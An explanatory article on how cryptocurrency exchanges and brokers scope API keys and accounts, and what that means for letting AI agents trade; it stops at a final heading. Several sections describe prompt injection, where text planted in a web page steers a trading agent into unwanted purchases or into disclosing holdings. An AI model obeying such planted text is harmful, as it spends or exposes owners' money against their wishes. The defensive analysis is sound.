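# What Exchange and Banking API Permissions Teach About Delegating Authority to AI Agents

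## What does it mean to let a program act on your account?

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that an organisation's computers accept from other people's programs. Cryptocurrency exchanges, stockbrokers and banks offer APIs so that a customer's software can read a balance, place an order or start a payment without anyone opening the website. Few customers want every program they use to have full control of their money, so these firms let them set permissions for each one, such as allowing a program to view the account but not trade, or to trade but not withdraw money.

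Letting a program act on your account involves three parties. The owner is the person or firm whose account it is. The agent is the software that acts for the owner. The venue is the exchange or broker that holds the account and checks each request before carrying it out. For a long time the agent was usually a script that followed fixed rules. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions. Venues began opening real accounts to AI agents in 2026. The American exchange Coinbase let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in June, and the German broker Scalable Capital followed, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). In September the broker Robinhood announced trading agents for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*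 (2026).

Suppose an owner has $10,000 on an exchange and asks an agent to keep it at 60% bitcoin and 40% cash. The account starts with $6,000 of bitcoin and $4,000 of cash. If bitcoin rises by 10%, the bitcoin is worth $6,600 and the whole account $10,600. Sixty per cent of the new total is $6,360, so the agent should sell $240 of bitcoin. This is an ordinary job. When Coinbase launched its service, its first example was an agent that moves a portfolio towards 60% bitcoin, 20% ether and 20% solana over some months. How does the order to sell $240 reach the exchange, and why does the exchange carry it out?

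### Keys, secrets and signatures

Binance's *Request Security* describes the procedure at one cryptocurrency exchange. The account owner creates an API key on the exchange's website and gets two long strings of characters, the key itself and a secret. The software sends the key with each request, and the exchange uses it to look up the account and permissions. The secret stays with the software.

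In Binance's worked example, the software places an order to buy one litecoin for 0.1 bitcoin. It writes the order as a single line of text containing the market, direction, quantity, price and current time in milliseconds. It then runs that line and the secret through HMAC-SHA-256, a function whose output nobody can work out without the secret. The result is a 64-character signature, which the software sends with the order.

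The exchange has its own copy of the secret, so it can repeat the calculation on the order it received. If the two results match, the sender must have held the secret. A match also rules out tampering, because changing the quantity from 1 to 10 on the way, for example, would make the signature invalid. Binance's *HMAC Signature* lists both benefits. Binance also accepts key pairs, where the owner uploads a public key and signs with a private key that they keep to themselves, so someone who broke into the exchange would find no key they could sign with.

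Each order also includes a timestamp, which limits how long the request is valid. Binance's default limit is five seconds, and the software can set a different one, up to sixty seconds. Binance checks the time when the request arrives and again just before sending the order to the market. Someone who copies a signed request can't use it after the limit has passed.

The exchange must then check whether the key is allowed to make that request. Each type of request on Binance requires a particular permission, and a new key cannot trade until the owner turns on trading.

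### Who is asking, and what they may do

A valid signature proves only who is asking. Computer scientists call this authentication, and distinguish it from authorisation, which determines what the asker may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, illustrates the difference with two airline employees who have both proved their identity to the computer but have different permissions. A reservations clerk may book and cancel seats, while a gate agent may also print the list of everyone on the flight. The airline withholds the list from the clerk so that, when the police ask for it, the request goes to the right manager.

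Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall with one door, where a guard must check every request. They called this rule complete mediation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the owner may have changed the permissions since. Coinbase follows the rule with AI agents by checking the owner's approval on every call. It also warns that clearing a chat or deleting the agent's installed instructions does not end the agent's access. Revocation, the withdrawal of authority already given, has to happen in the Coinbase account settings because Coinbase keeps the record of that authority outside the agent.

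Account owners who wanted a program's help used to give it their password, which mixed authentication with authorisation. The website treated anyone with the password as the owner, so the program could do whatever the owner could. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this causes. The program has to store the password, usually in plain text, and the website has to keep supporting passwords despite their known weaknesses. The owner cannot limit the program to part of the account or to a period of time. To revoke one program's access, the owner has to change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

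API keys fix most of this. The owner can give each program its own key, with its own permissions, and delete one key without affecting the others. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, gets a similar result without asking the owner to copy keys. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she stores on another site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, without giving the printing service her password. The server then issues the service an access token, a string that stands for a stated scope (the set of actions the token allows) and lifetime.

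The rebalancing agent can get its access in the same way. Its application sends the owner to the exchange's sign-in page, the owner approves the requested permissions, and the exchange issues a token that the application presents with each later request. Coinbase supports both API keys and OAuth. Its API keys have a few broad permissions. Coinbase describes its OAuth scopes as finer, because each covers a particular action on a particular resource, and it advises developers to request only the scopes they need.

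### Least privilege and the confused deputy

That advice is an old principle. Saltzer and Schroeder called it least privilege and wrote that every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rebalancing agent has to read balances and prices and place orders. It never has to send bitcoin to an outside address, so its key should not allow that. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The military rule of "need-to-know" is the same idea applied to secrets. The exchange Kraken applies least privilege to its tool for AI agents, which in its standard installation has no key and cannot trade live. An owner who wants live trading must add what Kraken's instructions call a "least-privilege API key".

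However, an owner can only choose among the permissions on offer, and the smallest one that covers the job may still be far too broad. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from a company that sells login and permission software, describes a customer-support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The billing system has a single scope for making changes, so the access controls would also let the agent refund a $10,000 order in full if a customer asked.

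A program can also misuse authority that it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

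The compiler's code for writing debugging output had been correct until the operators gave it the extra permission. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which to use. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program switch between two sets of authority, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant access to it. Under that system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the customer had none for the billing records.

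### When a language model chooses the actions

AI agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a company exposes its data or functions through an MCP server, and the AI application connects to that server as a client. At an exchange, these functions include reading a balance and placing an order. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the version released that month aligned its authorisation with OAuth 2.0.

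An AI agent reaches an account through the same kind of API as earlier programs, but a language model now decides which requests to send, based on instructions in everyday language. The instruction "Keep it at 60% bitcoin and 40% cash" doesn't specify how far the mix may drift before the agent trades, whether cash means dollars or a token pegged to the dollar, or whether next month's deposit counts. A programmer who writes a rebalancing script has to settle these points in advance, whereas a language model settles them as it goes. Coinbase tells owners that the model will have to infer any details missing from a vague request, and recommends stating the order type, amount, asset and portfolio in one instruction. In its tests, less capable models sometimes traded the wrong product, buying ether against dollars when the owner meant ether against the dollar-pegged token USDC.

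Behaviour also varies between models, and even between two versions of one assistant. Coinbase found that Claude shows a preview of an order and asks for confirmation, while ChatGPT places the order in one turn. Claude's desktop application refused most of the orders that its web version created. The permissions could be identical in all these cases. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proving an agent's identity doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Testing a rebalancing script shows what it will do whenever it gets the same inputs, but testing an AI agent shows at best how often it behaves a certain way.

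Many organisations do not give their agents separate credentials. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity. Shared keys have one of the faults that Hardt found in shared passwords, since an organisation cannot revoke one agent's access without revoking it for all the others that share the key.

The most serious change is that instructions can come from someone other than the owner. A language model receives the owner's request as text, just as it receives the web pages, documents and messages it reads for the job, and it may follow instructions in any of them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in what an AI agent reads to make it follow their instructions. Auth0 adds that an outside tool's reply can steer an agent in the same way. Suppose the rebalancing agent looks up the news before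 trading, and one page contains an instruction for AI agents to put all available cash into an obscure token. If the model complies, the exchange receives an order that passes both authentication and authorisation, because it is correctly signed with the right key and the key allows that action.

This is close to Hardy's story. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, draws the connection, predicts a flood of confusable deputies, and recommends capabilities as the cure. The 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol also warns of confused deputies, in its case MCP servers that stand between a user and someone else's API. Capabilities would help where an attacker names something the agent shouldn't touch on the attacker's behalf, as the Tymshare customer did. They help less with the obscure token, because the same trading permission covers both the trades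 the owner wants and the purchase the attacker wants. The exchange could tell the two apart only if someone narrowed that permission to bitcoin and dollars.

### What the venue accepts and what the owner wants

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has warned that AI trading agents can act beyond their authority, The News International reported. "Authority" can mean what the venue will accept, which a permission records, or what the owner wants, which is usually much narrower. The venue checks every request, but a request can pass that check and still go beyond what the owner wants.

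A key that can read the $10,000 account and trade in it allows much more than keeping the account at 60% and 40%. The exchange will accept an order from that key to sell all the bitcoin at three in the morning, to buy any listed coin (Coinbase offers more than 900 trading pairs), or to make the same $240 trade back and forth a hundred times. The target exists only in the owner's typed instruction to the agent, and the exchange does not check orders against that instruction.

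Coinbase enforces spending limits and permissions on its own servers, where neither the prompt nor the agent can change them. It also lets an agent pay up to 5 USDC at a time for market data, but an owner who sets a budget of 1 USDC for the whole job relies on the agent to keep count. Coinbase warns in its documentation that "An instruction to the agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit". When it launched the service in June, Coinbase compared it to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, and promised exact rules on trade size later. The server-enforced trading limits arrived in November, according to *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (Bulusu, 2026). Until then, an owner who wanted no trade above $500 could tell the agent so and keep the portfolio small, but could not have Coinbase refuse a larger order.

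Limits like these bring what the agent is allowed to do closer to what the owner wants, but the two still differ. With a maximum of $500 an order, the agent can still spend $500 on the wrong coin. The limit can also block a trade the owner wants. If bitcoin falls by 30%, the $6,000 holding shrinks to $4,200 and the account to $8,200, so the agent must buy $720 of bitcoin to get back to 60%. The exchange will reject that order for exceeding the limit, even though it is what the owner asked for.

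## What can the holder of an exchange or brokerage key do?

An API key works for anyone who holds it. The owner of the $10,000 account wants only the rebalancing agent to use the key, but a thief who copies it from a badly protected file can use it too. The company behind the agent can also use it if the owner has pasted it into the company's website. Someone who takes over the agent by prompt injection can use the key without copying it. In each case the exchange receives a correctly signed request. How much any of these people can do depends on the restrictions the owner has put on the key, and most restrictions stop only some of them.

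### Viewing, trading and transferring

A Coinbase key can have four permissions. View covers reading balances, past transactions and profile information, and Trade covers buying and selling. Transfer lets the software send and receive funds "on and off platform", and Receive lets it create new addresses for incoming payments. Coinbase's *Advanced Trade Scope & Permissions* lists the permission a key needs for each request to the trading system. Placing, changing or cancelling an order requires Trade, but previewing one requires only View. An owner who is unsure about the rebalancing agent could therefore give it a View key, let it work out and preview the $240 sale, and then place the order by hand.

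A trade-only key can read the account and place orders but cannot withdraw funds. This prevents the most obvious theft, because the exchange rejects any request to send the bitcoin to a thief's own address. Thieves have still taken money out through trades alone.

Broad permissions cause trouble when a job needs slightly more than trading. Coinbase customers can divide their holdings into portfolios, and a key needs the Transfer permission to move money between them. Coinbase defines the same permission to include sending funds off the platform. If the rebalancing agent had to move cash from a second portfolio, the owner would have to give it a key that could also send money out of the account. Binance's *What Are API Keys and Security Types?* lists separate permissions for moving funds between a customer's own accounts inside Binance, for making withdrawals, and for taking out and repaying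 margin loans, which are secured on the assets in the account.

Coinbase's OAuth scopes are finer than its key permissions in most places, but an application that signs in through OAuth needs the same scope to preview an order as to place one, so the owner can't allow previews without also allowing trades. According to Coinbase's list, a scope for reading transactions is also enough to close a position, and a scope for reading accounts is enough to delete a portfolio. If those entries are right, an owner who approves a scope with "read" in its name may also be allowing the application to make changes.

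Kraken has a longer list of key permissions. It separates placing orders from cancelling them, and reading the account's ledger from exporting it. Kraken advises that a key given to a third party for trading should be able to place and cancel orders, should probably be able to see open orders, and should almost certainly not be able to withdraw funds. HaasOnline, which sells trading bots, tells its customers to turn on Kraken's permissions for querying balances, orders and ledger entries and for creating and cancelling orders, and to leave off deposits, withdrawals, data export and Kraken's "Earn" feature.

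With a finer list of permissions, an owner could give a second program a key that can see and cancel orders but not place them, and have that program watch the rebalancing agent. On Coinbase the watching program could also place orders, because placing and cancelling both require the Trade permission. But a finer list also gives owners more permissions to set incorrectly. Kraken warns that a key with too few permissions will run into "Permission denied" errors, while one with too many exposes the owner to unnecessary risk if it leaks. An owner who keeps getting those errors may be tempted to grant every permission.

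### Locks on withdrawals

A withdrawal lock is any rule that stops money leaving an account. The simplest is to leave the withdrawal permission off the key. This is enough for the rebalancing agent, which never needs to withdraw money. Some programs do, such as one that moves each month's profits to the owner's private wallet, and for those the exchange needs a way to tell good withdrawals from bad ones.

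An exchange can limit a withdrawal key by restricting where the money can go. Binance.US, Binance's American counterpart, lets customers keep an allowlist of approved crypto addresses for withdrawals. If the exchange sends money only to addresses on the list, a thief with a withdrawal key can move the owner's bitcoin only to the owner's own wallet. This protection depends on how the list can be changed, because a thief who has broken into the account itself could add an address and use it a minute later.

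Waiting periods deal with this because the exchange holds back a new address or a transfer long enough for the owner to notice and cancel it. *Coinbase Introduces Transfer Protections for Enhanced Security in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (Miller, 2026) describes a version that Coinbase introduced in June 2026. Customers can set time delays and daily limits on crypto transfers and cash withdrawals, and can require trusted contacts to verify them. Miller presents the feature as protection against coercion. A robber can force an owner to start a transfer, but would then have to wait out the delay or find the trusted contact.

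### Where, in which markets and for how long

Every request reaches the exchange from an IP address, the number that identifies a computer's connection to the internet. A key's owner can list the allowed addresses, and the exchange then rejects requests made with that key from anywhere else. Kraken claims that this "prevents almost all key misuse even if the key is leaked". It gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound for copied keys, since the thief would also have to get into the agent's computer. The list does not stop prompt injection, because the attacker's order then comes from the agent's computer, at an allowed address.

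Binance goes further and makes other permissions depend on the list. According to a Binance (2018) help page, last updated in March 2025, a key whose secret Binance generated can only read the account until the owner restricts it to certain addresses. Owners can avoid this by generating their own key pair or by switching off the default security controls. Binance requires the list for withdrawals. The exemption for key pairs is questionable, because a thief who copies the private key from the owner's computer can use it from anywhere.

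Address lists are awkward for people whose internet provider keeps changing their IP address. Binance suggests that these people use sub-accounts, because software can update a sub-account's list automatically. Address lists are also a poor fit for an AI assistant that runs on its maker's servers, because the account owner doesn't control those servers' addresses. For remote connections, Coinbase instead has a list of ten approved applications, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

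A list of permitted markets protects against some prompt injections. Binance gives the example of a key that can trade only bitcoin against the dollar-pegged token USDT. Kraken also lets owners restrict a key to certain trading pairs and limit position size. If the rebalancing agent's key were limited to trading bitcoin and dollars, the exchange would refuse the planted order for an obscure token, even if the web page had fooled the model. The attacker could still get the agent to put everything into bitcoin or sell all of it, because the key permits both trades.

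Expiry is meant for keys that owners have forgotten. People try a trading bot or tax program, stop using it and leave its key active for years, and in that time the company that made the program may be hacked. Binance used to remove the trading permission after 30 days, but only from keys without an address list. Its *Updates to API Key Permission Rules (2021-07-26)* (2021) extended this to 90 days, after which the owner had to turn trading back on by hand. Binance ended the rule in October 2023. Since 30 January of that year, a stricter rule had limited keys with a Binance-generated secret and no address list to read-only access.

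Binance.US still has a 90-day rule, but it counts from the last use. If a key has no address list and nobody has used it for 90 days, the exchange makes it read-only. This restricts the key of a forgotten tax program, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies a key that the rebalancing agent uses every week, because each of the agent's requests restarts the 90 days. A fixed expiry date would stop that thief eventually, though possibly after 89 days. Binance.US also advises customers to consider replacing all their keys every 90 days, and Binance recommends doing so monthly or more often.

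Binance and Kraken advise owners to use a different key for each job. In Kraken's example, a firm gives its market-data service a read-only key, its order system a trading key and its accounting system a key for the ledger. Someone who breaks into the accounting system can then read the firm's records but can't move its money.

Kraken's command-line software also includes a dead man's switch, which cancels all open orders if the trading program stops sending regular signals. If the rebalancing agent crashed after placing an order to buy bitcoin well below the market price, the switch would cancel the order. Without the switch, the order could stay open for days and be filled if the price fell sharply.

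The three exchanges' documentation compares as follows.

| | Coinbase | Kraken | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing and cancelling orders | One permission | Two permissions | One permission for spot and margin trading |
| Moving money between the owner's own accounts | Same permission as sending it out | Funds permissions separate querying, depositing and withdrawing | Separate from withdrawals |
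| List of permitted computers | Optional | Optional, strongly recommended | Required for withdrawals, and by default for trading with a Binance-generated secret |
| List of permitted markets | Agents: choice of products | Trading pairs, with position limits | Trading pairs |
| Expiry | Owner deletes the key | Keys from browser sign-in expire | No timed expiry since October 2023 |
| Separate pot of money | Portfolio | Sub-account | Sub-account |

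### The limited trading authorisation

Stockbrokers let customers delegate trading without withdrawal rights long before they had APIs. A customer who wants an adviser to manage an account can sign a limited trading authorisation, a form that lets the adviser buy and sell in the account but not take money out. A full authorisation also covers withdrawals. Under the limited form, the broker carries out the adviser's orders as though the customer had placed them, but refuses a request to send the proceeds to the adviser's own bank account.

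A trade-only key divides authority in the same place. The form, however, names a person the broker can identify and telephone, while a key can reach a stranger if someone saves it in the wrong folder. Neither the form nor the key limits how much of the account is at risk. An adviser with a limited trading authorisation can put a customer's entire savings into one bad share, and a rebalancing agent with a trade-only key can do the same with the whole $10,000.

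### Giving the agent its own money

The usual answer in 2026 is for the owner to open a separate account for the agent, holding only the money the owner puts in. *x402 agent spending controls*, from the digital asset infrastructure company Fireblocks, explains this approach for agents that make payments. The agent's own code has no spending cap, so a firm should rely on the rules Fireblocks enforces and on the balance of the agent's vault, which is a "hard ceiling" on what the agent can spend.

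An owner might keep $40,000 at one venue but need a rebalancing agent to manage only $10,000 of it. With an ordinary trade-only key, one mistaken order could involve the full $40,000. Putting the agent's $10,000 in a separate account caps the loss at that amount, unless the agent can refill the account by itself or take on debts larger than the balance. The cap is the same for a bad instruction, a model error or a successful attack, so the owner doesn't have to predict what might go wrong.

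Several venues now offer such accounts or something similar. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* mentions that the exchanges Gemini and OKX also let customers give control to AI agents, and that the wallet maker MetaMask is releasing a wallet for agents.

### Robinhood: one account to trade in, all accounts to read

Robinhood (2026) opened its service to customers' own AI agents on 27 May. The customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, opens a dedicated agentic account and funds it. The agent can trade only in that account. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. A companion product gives the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change.

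A connected agent can trade only in the customer's agentic account, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that it can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists. If an owner keeps $10,000 in the agentic account and $30,000 elsewhere at Robinhood, the agent cannot trade with the $30,000 but can see how it is invested. Robinhood warns that once the data reaches the AI provider, it has left Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms. An attacker who cannot make the agent withdraw money may still use prompt injection to get it to reveal what the owner has, which is useful for planning a fraud.

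Broad read access is useful for some jobs. Robinhood suggests having an agent check whether a portfolio has too much money in one share or industry, and an agent that sees only a quarter of the portfolio would do this badly. But the rebalancing agent needs only the balance of the account it trades in, and the customer has no equivalent of Coinbase's View permission with which to narrow what it can read. Robinhood was stricter with the credit card, where by default the agent sees neither the main card number nor any other Robinhood account information.

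The $10,000 ceiling still roughly holds, but it now depends on which products Robinhood lets agents trade, as well as on the balance. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools, including ones for placing and cancelling share orders, and none moves money in or out. At first agents could place only "long" orders, so they could buy shares and sell shares they had bought, but not bet on a fall. Somebody who buys a share outright can lose no more than its price. Robinhood later added options trading, and in July planned to add crypto, The Information reported. Robinhood warns in its risk notice that certain complex options strategies, including those with several parts, can lose more than the original investment. But according to the comparison site Finder, agents cannot place orders for options with several parts, nor can they transfer, stake or lend crypto.

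Robinhood announced its own agents in September. Its *Put institutional power to work* advertises the same dedicated account for them, with a setting, on by default, that requires the customer to approve each trade.

### Coinbase: a portfolio, and limits that came later

When Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June, customers could let the agent use their main account or confine it to an isolated portfolio, where it could neither see nor touch their other holdings. The isolated portfolio restricts reading as well as trading, which makes it tighter than Robinhood's account in that respect.

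Coinbase now advises customers to create this portfolio before they connect an agent, and to put in only what they are willing to risk. The isolation covers only spot crypto, meaning coins bought and sold for immediate delivery. An agent can trade American futures only in the customer's default portfolio. The isolation also depends on what the owner selects on the approval screen. If the owner gives the agent write access to both its own portfolio and the main one, the agent can move money between them and so refill its own account.

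Coinbase's guide for AI agents puts less emphasis on the dedicated portfolio. It tells an agent to explain the portfolio only if the user asks how to limit access or how to find or create portfolios, and adds "Don't bring this up otherwise." It also tells the agent to request every scope that the intended features need, and not to settle for read-only access unless the user has explicitly asked for it. A customer whose assistant handles the setup may therefore never hear the advice about isolation on Coinbase's web page. That customer still sees the approval screen and can select a single portfolio there.

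The same guide gives weaker security advice to people who use Coinbase's command-line tool. It tells them to create a key with Trade and Transfer turned on, and to allow requests from any IP address if they have not set up a list of approved ones. The tool has no command for withdrawing money, but Coinbase defines the Transfer permission to include sending funds off the platform, and a thief who copies the key can write requests without using the tool. The owner of the rebalancing agent can remove this danger by leaving Transfer off, since the agent does not need to move money between portfolios.

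Coinbase has since added the trading limits it promised at the launch. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) dates them to 11 November, and Bulusu reports that customers can also choose which products an agent may use.

Coinbase checks every new or changed order against two trading limits, a maximum value for one order and a maximum for all orders in the past 24 hours. An owner might set these to $500 and $1,000. The $240 sale would go through. If an attacker persuaded the agent to sell all $6,000 of bitcoin, Coinbase would refuse the order, and even in smaller orders the agent could sell only $1,000 worth on the first day. Setting a limit to zero pauses the agent's orders, but limits never stop an agent from cancelling an order.

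Coinbase applies no limit unless the owner sets one. The limits don't cover closing a position, converting between currencies or transfers between the owner's portfolios. Coinbase values an order, excluding fees, when the agent submits it, so a market order can cost more than the limit if the price then moves. For purchases, the agent can avoid this by stating how much to spend instead of how much bitcoin to buy.

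Coinbase's rule against withdrawals also has one exception, for the small payments that agents make for market data. These payments are irreversible and come from the customer's ordinary USDC balance, so keeping the agent in a separate portfolio might not limit them. The agent can pay only the providers in Coinbase's catalogue, so an attacker could make it waste money on market data but could not name themselves as the payee. Coinbase also has a separate wallet product for agents, where the owner can set a spending cap per session that the agent cannot change.

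In its guide for agents, Coinbase says that being connected to an account does not authorise recurring trades. For a weekly rebalance, the owner must separately authorise a schedule and a trading policy, and the agent should decide in advance what to do if the market is closed or a price is missing. Requiring separate authorisation is sensible, but Coinbase's servers don't check whether the owner ever agreed to a schedule.

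### Kraken: a restricted key

Kraken's approach relies on the key more than on a separate account. Its software for agents can turn 152 of its commands into tools for a language model, and the owner chooses which groups of tools to make available. The "trade" group lets the agent place, change and cancel live orders. Withdrawals are in another group, "funding", which the owner of a rebalancing agent would leave off. Kraken marks orders, withdrawals and transfers as dangerous and by default requires approval for each one.

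These choices take effect on the owner's computer. An agent that can also run other programs there might restart Kraken's software with more groups turned on. The ordinary command-line program also reads the same stored key as the agent server. The key's permissions are safer because Kraken checks them on its own servers. Owners who sign in through the browser automatically get a key that expires and has no withdrawal rights. Those who create a key by hand have to choose its permissions themselves.

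The restricted key does not set aside any money. If the owner has $40,000 on Kraken, an agent with that key and the trading tools can trade with all of it, unless the owner has limited the key's position size or moved the $10,000 to a sub-account with its own key. Kraken advises owners to treat an agent that can trade live "the same as a logged-in user session".

The expiry date protects an owner who forgets about the agent, but it can also interrupt a job the owner still wants done. Once the key expires, the agent can no longer place orders. If bitcoin then rises 50% before the owner signs in again, the account's $6,000 of bitcoin becomes $9,000 while its cash stays at $4,000, so bitcoin makes up 69% of the account instead of the intended 60%.

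## Why can money be lost through a key that cannot withdraw?

When the $10,000 account pays more for a coin than the coin is worth, the seller gains the difference. A thief who controls the account's trading can arrange to be that seller, using their own account at the same exchange. The thief can then withdraw the money from their own account without requesting a withdrawal from the owner's.

Suppose a thief copies the rebalancing agent's trade-only key while the account holds $6,000 of bitcoin and $4,000 of cash. The thief sells $4,000 of the bitcoin at the ordinary price, which costs the owner only the fees and leaves $8,000 of cash. The thief then uses the $8,000 to buy 1,600 units of a little-known coin that normally trades at $1 but has been pushed to $5 by heavy buying. When the buying stops and the price returns to $1, the coins are worth $1,600. The owner has lost $6,400, and the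 account is worth $3,600, including the remaining $2,000 of bitcoin.

The owner loses $6,400 regardless of who sold the 1,600 coins. If the thief's account sold all of them, the thief gains $6,400. If it sold only half, and strangers who happened to own the coin sold the rest, the thief gains $3,200 and the strangers gain the other $3,200.

An account that spends an amount S on a coin at m times its true worth receives coins worth S/m and loses S × (1 − 1/m). At five times the true worth, it loses 80% of what it spends. At 2% above, it loses only $157 on $8,000. A thief therefore needs a price far from the coin's true worth, which is easiest to get in a thin market, where few people are offering to buy or sell. A large buy order there quickly uses up the cheap offers, and the rest of it is filled at much higher prices.

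In an extreme case alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Indicted for Conspiracy to Defraud Multiple Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, two men took over three customers' accounts at an American exchange on 29 October 2017 and used the $5 million in them to buy a token called GAS. The men had already bought GAS in accounts under false names, and they allegedly converted it into other currencies once the price had risen. The price then collapsed, and the three customers lost about $5 million. Krebs on Security (2020) quotes the indictment on a single order for about 8,000 GAS, which raised the price from about $18 to $2,400. Those tokens would have cost about $144,000 at the earlier price. The men had full logins, but this scheme required only the power to trade.

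### Two minutes on Binance

In early 2018 thieves used trading keys for the same purpose. According to the account Binance (2018) published the day after the attack, the thieves had been collecting customers' logins since January through websites that imitated Binance's. They created a trading API key in each account they got into, then did nothing until 7 March.

At 14:58 UTC that day they used the keys to place large buy orders for Viacoin, a small cryptocurrency, and the price shot up. The thieves had deposited Viacoin in 31 other accounts, and they sold it from there at the peak price. Binance believes they chose Viacoin because its market was thin. The buying lasted two minutes, and the thieves immediately tried to withdraw the bitcoin from those sales.

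None of the withdrawals went through, because the unusual trading triggered Binance's automatic risk system, which halted withdrawals for every customer. Binance also froze the Viacoin that the thieves had deposited, so the thieves lost money.

Some Binance customers lost money even though the exchange announced that "no funds have been stolen". Their accounts had bought Viacoin or other coins from people who had nothing to do with the attack. Binance said it could not reverse those trades, which would have meant taking bitcoin back from the sellers. A few days later, Binance offered the equivalent of $250,000 for information leading to the hackers' arrest, according to Bloomberg's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018).

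### Keys for sale and keys that leaked

By 2021 criminals were offering this kind of theft as a service. *How cybercriminals abuse API keys to steal millions* (Paganini, 2021) carries a report by researchers at the news site CyberNews, who looked at stolen keys on criminal forums and at keys that owners had accidentally published with their code. None of the exposed keys they found could withdraw, but more than 90% could trade. The accounts behind the published keys held about $5,000 on average and more than $1 million altogether.

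Advertisers on the forums claimed that they could extract up to 80% of an account's balance, which they would split with whoever supplied the key. By the formula above, an account loses 80% if it spends its whole balance buying assets at five times their worth. The researchers tried the methods successfully on their own Binance account, but the 80% figure is still only the advertisers' claim. They found no stolen keys for sale with withdrawal permission. This doesn't prove that such keys are rare, since a thief who had one could empty the account without help. Still, exchanges turn the withdrawal permission off by default, and the researchers' findings suggest that most owners leave it off.

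Companies that run trading bots, such as 3Commas, hold large numbers of customers' keys. On 20 October 2022, 3Commas learned that someone had used keys connected to its service to make unauthorised trades in a token called DMG on the exchange FTX. The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022) reported the company's explanation that thieves had probably obtained the keys through fake copies of its website or through malware. 3Commas denied any breach of its own records and pointed out that some victims had never been its customers. FTX offered affected users one-off compensation of up to $6 million, according to The Block's *FTX will compensate phishing victims up to $6 million, says Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022).

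By December, 3Commas had acknowledged unauthorised trades on Binance, OKX and other exchanges as well. Cryptoeazy's *3commas ceo confirms api key leak* (2022) reports that one Binance customer said a thief had used a leaked key to push up the prices of small coins. When screenshots of leaked keys appeared online, 3Commas' chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, called them fake. The news site ForkLog quotes him describing the affair as an "unprecedented information attack".

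Then an anonymous Twitter user published 100,000 keys, and on 28 December Sorokin confirmed that they had come from 3Commas (SiliconANGLE, *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack*, 2022). The company asked Binance, KuCoin and other exchanges to revoke every key connected to it. In the ten weeks between the trades on FTX and the confirmation, owners who believed the denials had no reason to delete their keys.

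Estimates of the losses differ. Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak* reports that ZachXBT, an independent investigator, confirmed 44 cases with losses of $14.8 million. The security company Halborn estimates $20 million, and a group of affected traders estimates about $22 million. ZachXBT's figure is the firmest, but it is also a minimum, because it includes only cases where the investigator had verified the victim's identity and ownership of the account.

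The CyberNews report also recommended IP address lists, but noted that they fail if the thief gets into the control panel of the owner's trading bot. In a later breach at 3Commas, customers reported unauthorised trades soon after someone had reset their passwords, mostly on accounts without two-factor login, according to Blockworks. The company said that the intruders had not obtained API secrets. Anyone who can log in to a bot service can have its bots place orders, which reach the exchange from the service's usual addresses.

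### Forbidden actions and forbidden results

Blocking an action does not prevent its result if someone can combine permitted actions to reach the same result. A trade-only key blocks withdrawals because the owner doesn't want anyone else to end up with the money. But someone using the key can still move the money out of the account by buying an asset at an inflated price from a seller they are working with.

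Checking every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, does not catch the theft in the worked example, because owners often sell bitcoin and some buy small coins. The theft depends on the price of the second trade and on who is selling, and the key's permissions limit neither. Whoever holds the key can therefore trade with anyone at any price, which in effect lets them pay anyone.

An owner can narrow the permitted actions until no combination of them leads to the forbidden result, but this is hard because the owner has to think of the combinations before an attacker does. The owner can instead limit the result itself, for instance by capping how much value the account may lose in a day. The same problem occurs outside finance. For example, a program that cannot delete a file may still be able to erase its contents by overwriting it.

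### How much the missing permission still helps

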